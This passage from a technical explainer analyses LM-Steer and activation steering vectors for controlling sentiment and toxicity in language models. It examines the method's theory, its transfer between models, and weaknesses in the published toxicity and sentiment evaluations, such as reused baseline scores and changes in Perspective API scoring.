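| A, expects a judgement | none | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| A | matrix W | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| A | vector w | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| B, expects an object | none | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| B | matrix W | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| B | vector w | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.71 |

The vector makes "She put the soup on the lovely" more than twice as likely. A stronger vector would make it even more likely, which is how a static bias damages fluency. The matrix can also reproduce the vector's behaviour if that fits the training data, since setting W₃₂ to 1 as well gives the same bias in both contexts.

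This flexibility often matters in real sentences. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists cases where a word's usual associations mislead, such as "bad" in "Not too bad actually". A static bias towards positive sentiment would lower the score of "bad" here as much as in "The food was bad". W could lower it after "The food was" and raise it after "Not too", if the two context vectors differ in a suitable way and the training texts contain enough such phrases.

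Han and colleagues show formally that no static bias can turn a model that always writes "AB" into one that writes "AB" and "BA" equally often. With a softmax, though, this counterexample depends on the original model giving "B" a probability of exactly zero at the start. No finite change to a logit can raise a probability of zero, so LM-Steer would fail on that model too.

In a less extreme example, suppose a model starts with "A" 90 percent of the time and "B" 10 percent of the time, and follows "A" with "B" 90 percent of the time and with another "A" 10 percent of the time. We want to make the two letters equally likely at the start without changing the probabilities after "A". A static bias has to multiply the odds of "B" by nine at every position, which also raises the probability of "B" after "A" from 90 to about 99 percent. A suitable W can change only the first choice, as long as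 neither context vector is a multiple of the other.

How much a matrix helps in practice depends on the task. In Han and colleagues' toxicity test on GPT-2 Large, a static bias came fairly close to LM-Steer, with an average maximum toxicity of 0.270 against 0.249. Many insults are unwelcome in nearly every context, so a blacklist is a reasonable tool for them.

W is also limited because the bias depends linearly on the context vector c. If c is halfway between the vectors for contexts A and B, the bias is halfway between their biases. W therefore cannot apply a bias only when two features of the context occur together, unless the model's layers have already combined them into a feature of c.

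### The hidden Markov model theorem

Han and colleagues arrived at the formula through a theorem about hidden Markov models, an older and simpler kind of text model. Such a model moves at random through a series of unseen states, and in each state it produces a word with probabilities that depend only on that state. One state might correspond to praising food and another to complaining about it.

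A language model could reproduce such a process if its context vector held the probability of each state given the text so far, and each output embedding held the word's probability in each state. The dot product of the two would be the word's overall probability:

P(word | text) = c·e = Σ_s P(state s | text) × P(word | state s)

The text so far might make praise 70 percent likely and complaint 30 percent likely. If "lovely" has a probability of 0.10 in the praise state and 0.01 in the complaint state, its overall probability is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.073.

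The theorem describes each state by a vector φ with two parts, one for meaning and one for the condition. States with similar condition parts tend to follow one another, so a text that starts out negative tends to stay negative. Giving a text a different condition means changing the condition part of its starting point and leaving the meaning part alone. According to the theorem, some matrix W, applied to all the word embeddings, has exactly the same effect on the whole text as this change at the start. (The W of the theorem replaces e with We, so it corresponds to I + εW in LM-Steer.)

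To find the probability of the next word, the hidden Markov model multiplies the starting distribution by a chain of matrices, with a state transition and an observed word for each step, and then by the next word's probabilities. Transforming the embeddings changes the last factor in this product, whereas changing the condition changes the first. The proof connects the two by moving the transformation to the start of the product. The order of matrices normally matters, but under certain assumptions the transformation can swap places with every matrix in between without changing the result. At the start, it multiplies each condition entry by the ratio of its new value to its old one.

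These are the assumptions, with all sums running over the hidden states:

- Σ φ_i² is the same for every entry i.
- Σ φ_i φ_j = 0 for any two different entries.
- Σ φ_i φ_j φ_k = 0 whenever k is a condition entry, unless i, j and k are all the same.
- The condition entries of the original starting point are not zero, because multiplying zero by a ratio cannot produce a new value.

The requirement on triple products is strong because it keeps meaning and condition from interacting, so a word's effect on the condition cannot depend on the subject. In real language it often does, as when "cold" is a complaint about soup but a compliment to beer.

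Han and colleagues tested whether the assumptions can all hold at once. They gave each of 200 hidden states a vector with 20 entries for meaning and one for the condition, then adjusted the vectors numerically to meet the assumptions while keeping the transition probabilities valid. From each of four random starts, the total violation fell from more than 1 to less than 0.00001. Hidden Markov models of this kind therefore exist, at least to a close approximation. The test used no text, so it is not evidence that human writing resembles these models.

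The step from hidden Markov models to language models is even weaker. The theorem treats c·e as a word's probability, but a real model puts c·e through a softmax, so adding εcᵀWe to the logit multiplies the word's odds instead of adding to its probability. The construction also requires at least as many embedding dimensions as hidden states, which would limit GPT-2 Large to 1,280 states. The theorem gives a reason to try a linear transformation, but it does not support the general claim in the 2024 version's abstract that linear transformations of word embeddings are "equivalent to steering language model generation styles". Han and colleagues end their slides by calling for a better theoretical framework for language models.

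### The universality proof

The appendix of the 2024 version has a different argument, meant to show that an LM-Steer can convert any distribution over texts of limited length into any other. For any two distributions D₁ and D₂, there are context vectors, word embeddings and a matrix W such that −W gives D₁ and +W gives D₂.

The proof reserves a separate entry in the vectors for every possible opening followed by every possible next word. Suppose that, after "The soup was", the word "lovely" has a probability of 0.02 under D₁ and 0.10 under D₂. The construction stores their average, 0.06, in the word's embedding at the entry reserved for this case. The matching diagonal entry of W is the difference divided by the sum:

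(0.10 − 0.02) / (0.10 + 0.02) = 0.67

Steering with +W gives 0.06 × (1 + 0.67) = 0.10, and steering with −W gives 0.06 × (1 − 0.67) = 0.02. The same arithmetic works for every other opening and word. As in the theorem, the dot product is the probability, without a softmax.

The argument is correct but has little bearing on GPT-2. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even two-token texts would need vectors with more than 2.5 billion entries, while GPT-2 Large's have 1,280. More importantly, the proof assumes that the context vectors and embeddings can be chosen to suit the two distributions. Someone steering a pretrained model has to take both as they are and can choose only the 1.6 million entries of W. Experiments are needed to show whether those entries are enough to make a particular model more polite or more cheerful.

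### Scaling and adding steers

Under LM-Steer's formula, doubling ε doubles the change to every logit in a given context, and using two steers together, as ε₁W₁ + ε₂W₂, adds their changes. A user can therefore train one matrix for sentiment and another for toxicity and combine them without further training.

The probabilities do not follow such simple rules, because the softmax that produces them is nonlinear. In context A of the example above, W raised the probability of "lovely" from 0.47 to 0.84. Half of W raises it to 0.69, close to the midpoint of 0.66. Twice W raises it to 0.96, whereas a straight line through the first two values would reach 1.22, an impossible probability.

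*LM-Switch* includes two theorems that limit how far the probabilities can stray from a straight line. Write P₀ for the unsteered distribution over texts of L tokens and P_ε for the distribution at steering value ε. For scaling by a factor k, the bound is

‖P_kε − [(1 − k)P₀ + kP_ε]‖₁ ≤ 2|k(1 − k)| ε² L² λ(e^λ − 1)

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of W, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all possible texts. For adding two steers, it is

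‖P_{W₁+W₂} − [P_{W₁} + P_{W₂} − P₀]‖₁ ≤ 10 ε d L² D²

where d is the number of entries in an embedding and D is an upper limit on how much either matrix can stretch a vector. Both results also require every context vector and every embedding to have a length of at most 1.

That last requirement is unrealistic if taken literally, because it keeps all the unsteered logits between −1 and 1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, no token could then have a probability above about 0.015 percent. The proofs can allow for longer vectors, but the bounds become looser.

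The bounds are already very loose. For GPT-2 Large, with ε at 0.001 and texts of 20 tokens, the bound for adding steers is 5,120 × D². The quantity on the left can never exceed 4, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.028. At that size, neither steer can change any logit by more than 0.00003, which is too little to notice in the text. The bound for scaling has the same problem. If W stretches vectors by up to 5, a steer at the default value can change a logit by at most 0.005. Yet the bound for increasing the strength fivefold, as Han and colleagues did when they generated text, is about 12, which is more than the largest possible difference of 10.

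The scaling theorem also contains an error as printed. Its bound uses the eigenvalues of W, but the proof needs the largest singular value, the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector. In the example above, where the only nonzero entry is W₁₂ = 1, every eigenvalue is zero but the largest singular value is 1. The printed bound is therefore zero, which implies that the probability of "lovely" follows a straight line as steering strength increases, but the probabilities at half and full strength do not fit one.

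Scaling and adding may still work well. The softmax is smooth, so small changes combine almost linearly regardless of the constants in a theorem. But there is no mathematical guarantee at the strengths people use, so the evidence for continuous and combined control comes from measurements.

### What a trained matrix contains

A matrix with 1.6 million entries is hard to interpret by looking at it. Singular value decomposition rewrites it as a sum of simple parts in order of importance, which turns the change to a logit into

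ε cᵀWe = ε Σ_i σ_i (c·u_i)(v_i·e)

Each part has a direction u_i in the space of contexts, a direction v_i in the space of words and a strength σ_i, its singular value. The product is large when the context lines up with u_i and the word with v_i. The three-word example has only one part, with u = (1, 0, 0) ("expects a judgement"), v = (0, 1, 0) ("pleasant") and σ = 1.

Han and colleagues decomposed the W that they had trained for detoxification and listed the tokens that best matched the leading word directions:

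| Direction | Some of the matching tokens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | bigot, stupid, coward, loser, clown |
| 1 | idiot, jerk, pathetic, fools |
| 3 | idiot, godd, damn |
| 5 | looms, hides, shadows, Whites, slippery, winds |
| 7 | lies, fiat, injust, manipulation |
| 8 | disabled, partisan, gun, failing, Republicans, Jeb |
| 9 | winners, upside |

They left out directions 2, 4 and 6, which matched only non-English tokens. ("Godd" and "injust" are fragments of longer words.)

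The two strongest directions are clearly about insults, even though W was learned without a list of bad words. The rest are more mixed. Words such as "Republicans" and "Jeb" are not toxic, but they may have been common in the angry comments used for training. If so, steering the model away from toxicity could also steer it away from certain political subjects. Direction 5 has no obvious theme, and the three omitted directions show that a direction can be strong in W without any visible connection to toxicity.

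The table shows only the words that match each part of W, not the contexts that match u_i, which determine whether the steer does anything more than a blacklist. If c·u₀ were about the same in every context, the strongest part of W would be a static bias against insults, and the list of tokens would look the same. The list alone also doesn't show whether the matching words become more or less likely, because that depends on the sign of c·u_i. Anyone who repeats the analysis should also check which version of the formula the code uses, since transposing W swaps the context and word directions.

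### Highlighting the words that carry a condition

A trained steer can also pick out the parts of an existing text that express a condition. The method that Han and colleagues describe runs the text through the model with and without the steer and compares the log probabilities of each token:

score = log P₀(token | earlier tokens) − log P_εW(token | earlier tokens)

When the model is steered away from toxicity, toxic words lose probability and get high scores. The user chooses how many passages to highlight and how long each may be. Dynamic programming then finds the passages with the highest total score without trying every combination.

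Unlike the table of tokens, these scores depend on the context. With the three-word model and the matrix W, "awful" scores 1.41 in context A, where its probability falls from 0.47 to 0.11. In context B it scores zero, because the steer has no effect there. The fixed vector w would give it 1.11 in context B as well.

Han and colleagues illustrate the method with five toxic sentences, including "I think sexism prevents this from being a real win for fat people." Five examples are too few to show how often the highlighting would agree with a human reader. Measuring this agreement would require texts in which people had marked the offending words.

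### Conditions that show in the wording

Like a change to the logits, LM-Steer influences later text only through the words that it helps to choose.

Han and colleagues therefore describe the method as suited to conditions that show in word choice. They doubt that it can handle more complex goals, such as controlling sentence structure or using persuasive techniques that involve logical reasoning. For example, a writer who wants to persuade a sceptical reader might concede a point early on and answer it later. None of the words in the concession favour the writer's side, and some favour the other, so steering towards the vocabulary of the writer's side would tend to remove the concession.

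Truthfulness is hard to steer for a similar reason. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* argues that word embeddings without context cannot represent truth, and gives the example "The world is flat", in which no single word is false. LM-Steer does have access to the context through c, but W would need to favour "round" over "flat" after "The world is", the reverse after "A sheet of paper is", and the right word for every other fact. A single matrix could do this in general only if the model's layers had already encoded the true answer in c in some consistent way.

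Stance falls in between. Supporters and opponents of a policy often use different words for the same thing, and W can learn these differences. But both sides can also use the same words to argue opposite positions.

LM-Steer also needs direct access to the context vector and the output embeddings, so it cannot run on a commercial service that returns only text or word probabilities.

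## What the toxicity and sentiment tests of LM-Steer show

Han and colleagues tested LM-Steer mainly on GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, and published their results in 2023 and 2024. The published scores are a poor basis for ranking LM-Steer against DExperts, even though both main tests use the set-up that Liu and colleagues designed for DExperts.

### The toxicity test

The steer was trained on public comments that human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. GPT-2 Large then continued 10,000 non-toxic prompts 25 times each, and Perspective API scored the continuations. Average maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

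| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| LoRA | 0.365 | 0.210 | 21.11 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts (large experts) | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |
| MuCoLa | 0.308 | 0.088 | 29.92 |
| Embedding tuning | 0.289 | 0.095 | 20.41 |
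| Static word bias | 0.270 | 0.154 | 18.28 |
| LM-Steer | 0.249 | 0.089 | 28.26 |

DAPT continues training GPT-2 on the 2 percent of web documents that Perspective API rated least toxic. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduced MuCoLa, which starts from random words and adjusts the whole continuation at once. Its target is text that a classifier gives less than a 1 percent chance of being toxic. Embedding tuning trains the word embeddings instead of a matrix that transforms them.

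LM-Steer has the lowest average maximum toxicity. *LM-Switch* also claims the lowest toxicity probability, but MuCoLa's is 0.001 lower, which is effectively a tie.

Both measures depend on the worst of 25 attempts, so they make toxicity look more common than it is. If all prompts were equally risky, GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.520 would mean that about 3 percent of its continuations were toxic, and LM-Steer's 0.089 would mean about 0.4 percent.

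### How close a static word bias comes

The static word bias scored 0.270, compared with 0.249 for LM-Steer. The gap is small but probably real, since it is about three times the standard deviation between LM-Steer's random seeds (0.007). The difference in toxicity probability is larger. With the static bias, 15 percent of prompts had at least one toxic continuation, compared with 9 percent with LM-Steer. This may be because a list of bad words handles most insults but misses sentences that are offensive only in context.

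The bias also had a much lower perplexity, 18.28 against 28.26. A stronger bias would presumably remove more toxicity but make the text less predictable, so a fair comparison would set both methods to the same perplexity. The table has only one setting for each, and a stronger bias might well close some of the gap in toxicity.

Embedding tuning raises the same doubt. Its toxicity probability of 0.095 is within one standard deviation (0.009) of LM-Steer's, and its perplexity is 20.41. It is clumsier, since it trains about 64 million numbers. Tuning GPT-2's shared embedding table also changes how the model processes the prompt, and Han and colleagues suspect this makes the model forget some of what it learned in pretraining. Still, the test only modestly supports the idea that detoxification needs a word bias that varies with context.

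### Scores from different years

The rows for unsteered GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT, GeDi and DExperts match those that Liu and colleagues published in 2021, digit for digit. Han and colleagues must have copied them, because generation involves random draws and a new run would almost certainly have changed some digits. The MuCoLa row also matches the one in the 2022 paper by Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, whose table repeats several of the 2021 rows.

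Copying scores is a problem because Perspective API doesn't always give the same text the same score. In early 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored old texts with the API for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The average maximum toxicity of the same outputs from UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, fell from 0.332 to 0.236. They found no announcement that explained the drop.

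If DExperts's score fell in the same proportion, it would go from 0.314 to about 0.22, below LM-Steer's 0.249. This is only an illustration, because Pozzobon and colleagues found that rescoring affected some methods more than others. But UDDIA's score changed by 0.096, which is more than LM-Steer's 0.065 lead over DExperts, so the copied scores cannot establish whether LM-Steer or DExperts is better at removing toxicity.

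The perplexities have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL as the reference model, while *LM-Switch* names GPT-2 Large, the model that produced the text. A model tends to give its own text a lower perplexity than another model would, so using GPT-2 Large probably favours LM-Steer.

LoRA, the static word bias and embedding tuning do not appear in the older tables, so Han and colleagues must have scored them themselves. Comparing these three methods with LM-Steer is therefore safer, though the API could also have changed between rounds of testing. LM-Steer did clearly better than LoRA and slightly better than the other two. Raising LoRA's rank, which gives it more trainable numbers, did not help much, as average maximum toxicity stayed between 0.351 and 0.365 for all four ranks from 8 to 64.

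### An unexplained gap between two tables

Han and colleagues chose the steering value on a development set, a separate group of prompts used for tuning. On that set, a steering value of five times the default gave an average maximum toxicity of 0.370 and a toxicity probability of 0.198. In the main test, the same value gave 0.249 and 0.089. Differences between random seeds are far too small to explain the gap between the two results.

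The development prompts may have been harder, or the API may have changed between the two tests. Unsteered scores for the development prompts would help show which, but the table repeats the GPT-2 and MuCoLa figures from the main test. At the default steering value, LM-Steer scores 0.542, higher than the 0.527 listed for no steering. Unless weak steering makes GPT-2 more toxic, those two numbers come from different prompts or different versions of the API.

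LM-Steer's ranking depends heavily on which table is used. With a score of 0.370, it would be about level with LoRA and GeDi and well behind DExperts. At eight times the default, it has a toxicity of 0.306 and a perplexity of 31.32 in the development table, almost the same as DExperts in the main table.

Another, smaller discrepancy appears in a table on combining LM-Steer with LoRA, which lists LM-Steer alone at 0.238 and 0.078 instead of 0.249 and 0.089, with identical perplexity and diversity. Either a second scoring of the same texts or a copying error could explain this.

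### What Perspective API gets wrong

Perspective API treats a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its score is an estimated probability that readers would see the comment that way. The prompts in the toxicity test come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its compilers also used the API's scores to pick 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, then cut each one into a prompt and a continuation.

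When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored this collection in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Many of the old scores had been clearly wrong. The score for a sentence introducing the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one defining arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The newer version of the API also detected swear words that the old one had missed because of unusual spelling. These examples suggest that the API improved, which is good for moderating comments but means that old and new scores can't be compared.

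The choice of prompts is less of a worry, because only 232 of the roughly 77,000 prompts originally rated non-toxic were rated toxic on rescoring. A sample of 10,000 is therefore still almost entirely non-toxic.

Rescoring also changed the ranking of models on HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for about six months. New scores for 13 of its 37 models led to 24 changes in rank on its main toxicity measure, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all published texts before comparing methods, and treating results as not comparable if their authors did not release the texts.

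Liu and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or was written by members of racial minorities. A detoxification method can therefore improve its score by avoiding certain groups or dialects, even in inoffensive text. Welbl and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found that methods that did well on RealToxicityPrompts made models worse at handling text about marginalised groups or in their dialects. Human raters also often disagreed with the classifier when it gave a strongly detoxified model's output a high toxicity score. Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, reported similar damage for African American English and for mentions of minority identities, which they blamed on accidental associations in the toxicity data.

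LM-Steer could also pick up such associations, because it learns from labelled comments. The comments come from a competition on unintended bias run by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, but their labels could still be biased. One of the leading directions in the detoxification matrix matches the word "disabled". Its neighbours include "inactive" and "disconnected", so the direction may have more to do with machines than with people.

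Han and colleagues also used the API to choose which words to print for each direction. They took the 20 tokens at each end, scored both groups with the API, and printed only the group with the higher toxicity. This makes the matrix look somewhat more related to insults than it would if they had printed both ends.

Perspective API will close after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from the closure for how researchers build their measuring tools. Anyone who wants to settle LM-Steer's comparison with DExperts on the original scale has less than three months left. After that, both sets of texts will have to be scored with a new classifier, preferably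 one whose exact version researchers can keep.

### What human readers noticed

Human judgments don't depend on the API, but there are too few of them for LM-Steer to be very useful. Four students compared 50 outputs, and most of their comparisons ended in ties.

This result would be expected even if LM-Steer worked very well. If only about 3 percent of unsteered continuations are toxic, 50 random ones will contain one or two toxic texts, and readers will see no difference in toxicity in the other pairs. Liu and colleagues ran a larger test of DExperts, with 960 pairs and three raters for each, but raters judged DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than they judged it more toxic. A more informative test would use prompts that often lead to toxic text, or show readers only the pairs in which at least one text looks possibly toxic.

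### Sentiment in both directions

For the sentiment test, Han and colleagues trained the steer on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They used five times the default steering value for positive sentiment and minus five times for negative sentiment. The figures below are the percentages of continuations that a classifier labelled positive.

| Method | Neutral prompts, steered positive | Negative prompts, steered positive | Neutral prompts, steered negative | Positive prompts, steered negative |
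| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 99.1 |
| PPLM | 52.7 | 8.7 | 39.1 | 89.7 |
| DAPT | 77.2 | 14.2 | 33.3 | 87.4 |
| GeDi | 86.0 | 26.8 | 8.7 | 39.6 |
| DExperts | 94.5 | 36.4 | 3.8 | 36.0 |
| LM-Steer | 90.7 | 41.2 | 8.0 | 54.8 |

The figures for the unsteered model follow from how Liu and colleagues picked the prompts. They had GPT-2 write 25 continuations of each candidate prompt, then classed the prompt as neutral if 12 or 13 were positive, negative if none were, and positive if at least 24 were.

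DExperts did better than LM-Steer on neutral prompts in both directions. LM-Steer led by 5 points at turning negative prompts positive, but this means little because the standard deviation across its three runs was 6.3 points. DExperts was clearly better at turning positive prompts negative. It left 36 percent of the continuations positive, while LM-Steer left an average of 55 percent, with a standard deviation of 8 points across its three runs.

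For DExperts and GeDi, making positive prompts negative was much easier than the reverse. Liu and colleagues suggest that positive text is simply easier to turn negative than the other way round. LM-Steer shows hardly any difference, shifting negative prompts by 41 points and positive ones by 44. LM-Steer uses a single matrix for both directions, but that doesn't explain the similar shifts, because DExperts also just reverses the sign of its correction.

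LM-Steer's text was more fluent than DExperts' when steered positive (a perplexity of 41.2 against 45.8) and less fluent when steered negative (57.7 against 45.9). It was also more repetitive, with a Dist-1 of 0.46 and 0.48 in the two directions, against 0.56 and 0.60 for DExperts. The baseline rows again match the DExperts paper exactly. This matters less for the sentiment scores, because they come from a downloadable classifier rather than a service that changes without notice. The doubts about the reference model for perplexity remain.

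The classifier and the steer were both trained on film reviews from the same Treebank, so a steer could get a high score just by making the text sound like an enthusiastic film review. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov found this kind of dependence when they judged sentiment control with three classifiers. Methods trained on film reviews scored worse with a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, and methods trained on Yelp reviews scored worse with one trained on film reviews. DExperts was trained on the same film reviews as LM-Steer, so the problem affects the absolute scores of both more than the comparison between them.

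### Changing the strength and combining steers

The measurements show smooth control, although the bounds in the linearity theorems are too loose to guarantee it. In the development test, every increase in the steering value from one to eight times the default lowered both toxicity measures, and the toxicity probability fell from 0.560 to 0.118 overall. The reduction in average maximum toxicity shrank from 0.069 for the first increase to 0.014 for the last.

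Han and colleagues varied the sentiment steer from minus five to plus five times the default and plotted the classifier's scores at each setting. The whole distribution gradually became more positive as the setting increased, so a user can ask for mildly or very positive text.

Han and colleagues then combined this steer with the one for detoxification, whose strength they varied from zero to five times the default. Both steers kept working, but each also affected the property the other was meant to control. They note that negative sentiment may also bring more toxic comments. Harsh opinions and insults often go together in the training texts, so this is not necessarily a fault in the method. But someone who wants critical but polite reviews may have to turn up the detoxification.

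Combining LM-Steer with LoRA gave an average maximum toxicity of 0.258, lower than LoRA alone but slightly higher than LM-Steer alone. Perplexity rose to 41.78, far above that of either method alone. The two had been trained separately to reduce toxicity, so together they may have overcorrected.

### Data, size and speed

To see how much training data LM-Steer needs, Han and colleagues varied the number of comments from 30 to 10,000. With only 30, average maximum toxicity was already down to 0.322, but the steer had overfitted and perplexity was very high, a problem the toxicity score alone would not have shown. Above about 3,000 comments, LM-Steer balanced detoxification and quality well.

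LM-Steer trains 3.3 million numbers, far fewer than DAPT or DExperts. DAPT trains all 762 million of GPT-2 Large's weights. DExperts trains two additional models, which together have about 1.5 billion weights if each is the size of GPT-2 Large, or about 250 million if each is the size of the smallest GPT-2.

How much generation time LM-Steer saves depends on the method it is compared with. LM-Steer takes 1.24 times as long as unsteered GPT-2 Large. DExperts with large experts runs three models of the same size for each word, so it needs about three times the computation of the unsteered model. With small experts, it needs only about a third more, which is close to LM-Steer's overhead. MuCoLa adjusts each text in up to 250 rounds, and each round requires a forward and a backward pass through the model. DAPT adds no generation time, and neither does LoRA once the user has merged its trained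 part into the weights, or LM-Steer if the embeddings are transformed in advance.

### Moving a steer to another model

A matrix trained for one model doesn't work directly in another. Vectors have 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,280 in GPT-2 Large, and even two models with vectors of the same length would use the entries differently. Han and colleagues therefore translate the new model's vectors into the old model's space.

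They first took 4,000 of the most common words that both vocabularies contain, to serve as anchors. They then trained a matrix H to turn the new model's embedding of each anchor word, e₂, into the old model's embedding of the same word, e₁:

He₂ ≈ e₁

In the old model, W adds c₁ᵀWe₁ to a word's logit, apart from the factor ε. To use W in the new model, they apply H to both the context vector and the embedding:

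(Hc₂)ᵀ W (He₂) = c₂ᵀ (HᵀWH) e₂

So HᵀWH is the steering matrix for the new model, and it needs no further training on toxic comments. In the three-word example from the previous section, the first entry marks judgements, the second measures pleasantness, and the only non-zero entry of W is W₁₂. If the new model stores these two features in the opposite order, H swaps them. The only non-zero entry of HᵀWH is then in row 2 and column 1, the correct position for the new order.

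Real embeddings don't line up this neatly, and Han and colleagues found that the text became unstable at large steering values. They therefore reduced the value from the usual 5ε₀ to 0.5ε₀, where ε₀ is the default.

They put the instability down to the imprecise mapping, but the formula may also contribute to it. H learns only from embeddings, and the right mapping for context vectors can be different. Suppose that H maps the embeddings perfectly and the two models give every word the same logit. Then

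c₂·e₂ = c₁·e₁ = c₁·He₂ = (Hᵀc₁)·e₂

for every word, so c₂ equals Hᵀc₁ if the embeddings cover the whole space. Applying H to c₂ gives HHᵀc₁, which is the same as c₁ only if HHᵀ is the identity matrix, as it is when H merely rotates vectors. If H also doubles their length, HHᵀc₁ is four times c₁ and the steering is four times too strong. A smaller ε corrects an error of this kind. If H stretches some directions more than others, though, no single ε can correct them all. Undoing Hᵀ, instead of applying H, would give the right context vector in this idealised case.

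The transfers worked to a useful degree. A steer trained on GPT-2 Large reduced average maximum toxicity to 0.307 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.308 in GPT-2 Medium. It also lowered toxicity in larger models, up to the 6-billion-weight GPT-J. Han and colleagues note that 0.307 is about as good as the best baseline, DExperts, but that comparison again relies on a score from 2021. All these models share essentially the same vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't show how well a steer would transfer to a model that splits text into tokens differently.

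### Larger and newer models

Han and colleagues also trained steers for Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI:

| Pythia model | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14M | 0.208 | 0.04 | 85.67 |
| 70M | 0.213 | 0.06 | 54.84 |
| 160M | 0.223 | 0.07 | 35.24 |
| 410M | 0.255 | 0.13 | 36.71 |
| 1B | 0.286 | 0.17 | 31.34 |
| 1.4B | 0.289 | 0.15 | 31.63 |
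| 2.8B | 0.328 | 0.17 | 32.90 |

Average maximum toxicity rises with every increase in model size. Han and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to control. They may be right, but the table has no unsteered scores, so the larger models may simply have been more toxic to begin with. The smallest model may also have scored low because its text, with a perplexity of 86, was often too garbled to contain a recognisable insult. The same steering value ε can also be weaker in one model than in another, because its strength depends on the length of the model's vectors.

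With the steer, GPT-J's average maximum toxicity fell from 0.364 to 0.265, and its toxicity probability fell from 0.229 to 0.124. Perplexity hardly changed, from 18.70 to 18.26. GPT-J has more than twice as many weights as the largest Pythia model in the table but ended up less toxic, which is evidence against a simple rule that bigger models resist steering.

The GPT-J result may also be the better guide to how much LM-Steer reduces toxicity. Liu and colleagues did not test GPT-J, so the unsteered score cannot come from their paper, and Han and colleagues probably scored the steered and unsteered texts at around the same time. LM-Steer reduced GPT-J's average maximum toxicity by 27 percent. The reduction for GPT-2 Large, whose unsteered score dates from 2021, appears to be 53 percent. The models differ in other ways, but the change in the API probably accounts for some of that larger figure.

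GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia learned only to continue text. Developers usually train current chat models further to follow instructions and avoid abusive language, so harmless prompts should produce few insults even without steering. A test of LM-Steer on such a model would need prompts that still provoke toxic replies and a check that steering doesn't undo any of the later training.

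## Steering by adding a vector to the hidden states

A steering vector acts earlier than LM-Steer, while the model still has layers of computation to run. The rule is

h ← h + αv

where h is a token's hidden state at some layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the text the other way. The difficult part is finding a v that makes text cheerful, formal or whatever else the user wants.

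### Ways to find the vector

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the smallest GPT-2 write a chosen target sentence with no prompt. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with the target from 0 to 100. Adding the vector at layer 6 of 12 scored 100, and adding it only at the first position still scored 99.8. The score was 34 at the input embeddings and 7 just before the output embeddings.

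The failure near the output would be expected if the vector acts there as a static word bias, which can make "soup", "was" and "cold" likely but can't put them in order. Subramani and colleagues similarly suggest that too little of the model remains after that point.

To change sentiment, they averaged the vectors for 100 positive sentences, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added the difference to the vector of another sentence. "The desserts were very bland" stayed the same at strengths of 0.5 and 1, and became "very tasty" at 1.5. Changing positive to negative was less smooth. "The taste is excellent!" turned into repetitions of "bitter" at 1.5 and into "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.

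Each sentence needs its own optimisation run, which is slow. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) avoided this optimisation in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the hidden states at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" states from the "Love" states to get v. They added αv to the hidden states at the first positions of the user's prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

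That output declares love, which goes beyond positive sentiment. The two words in a pair differ in more than sentiment, and a vector made from a single pair contains all their differences. The effect on toxicity was modest. For OPT, a model with 6.7 billion weights, average toxicity fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while a perplexity-based measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8. For Llama 3, average toxicity fell from 0.114 to 0.108, with almost no loss of fluency.

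Averaging over many pairs reduces this noise. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used questions with two possible answers, A and B. Each question appears in two prompts that are identical except for the answer letter at the end. One letter matches the desired behaviour and the other matches its opposite:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(question, desired answer) − h(question, opposite answer)]

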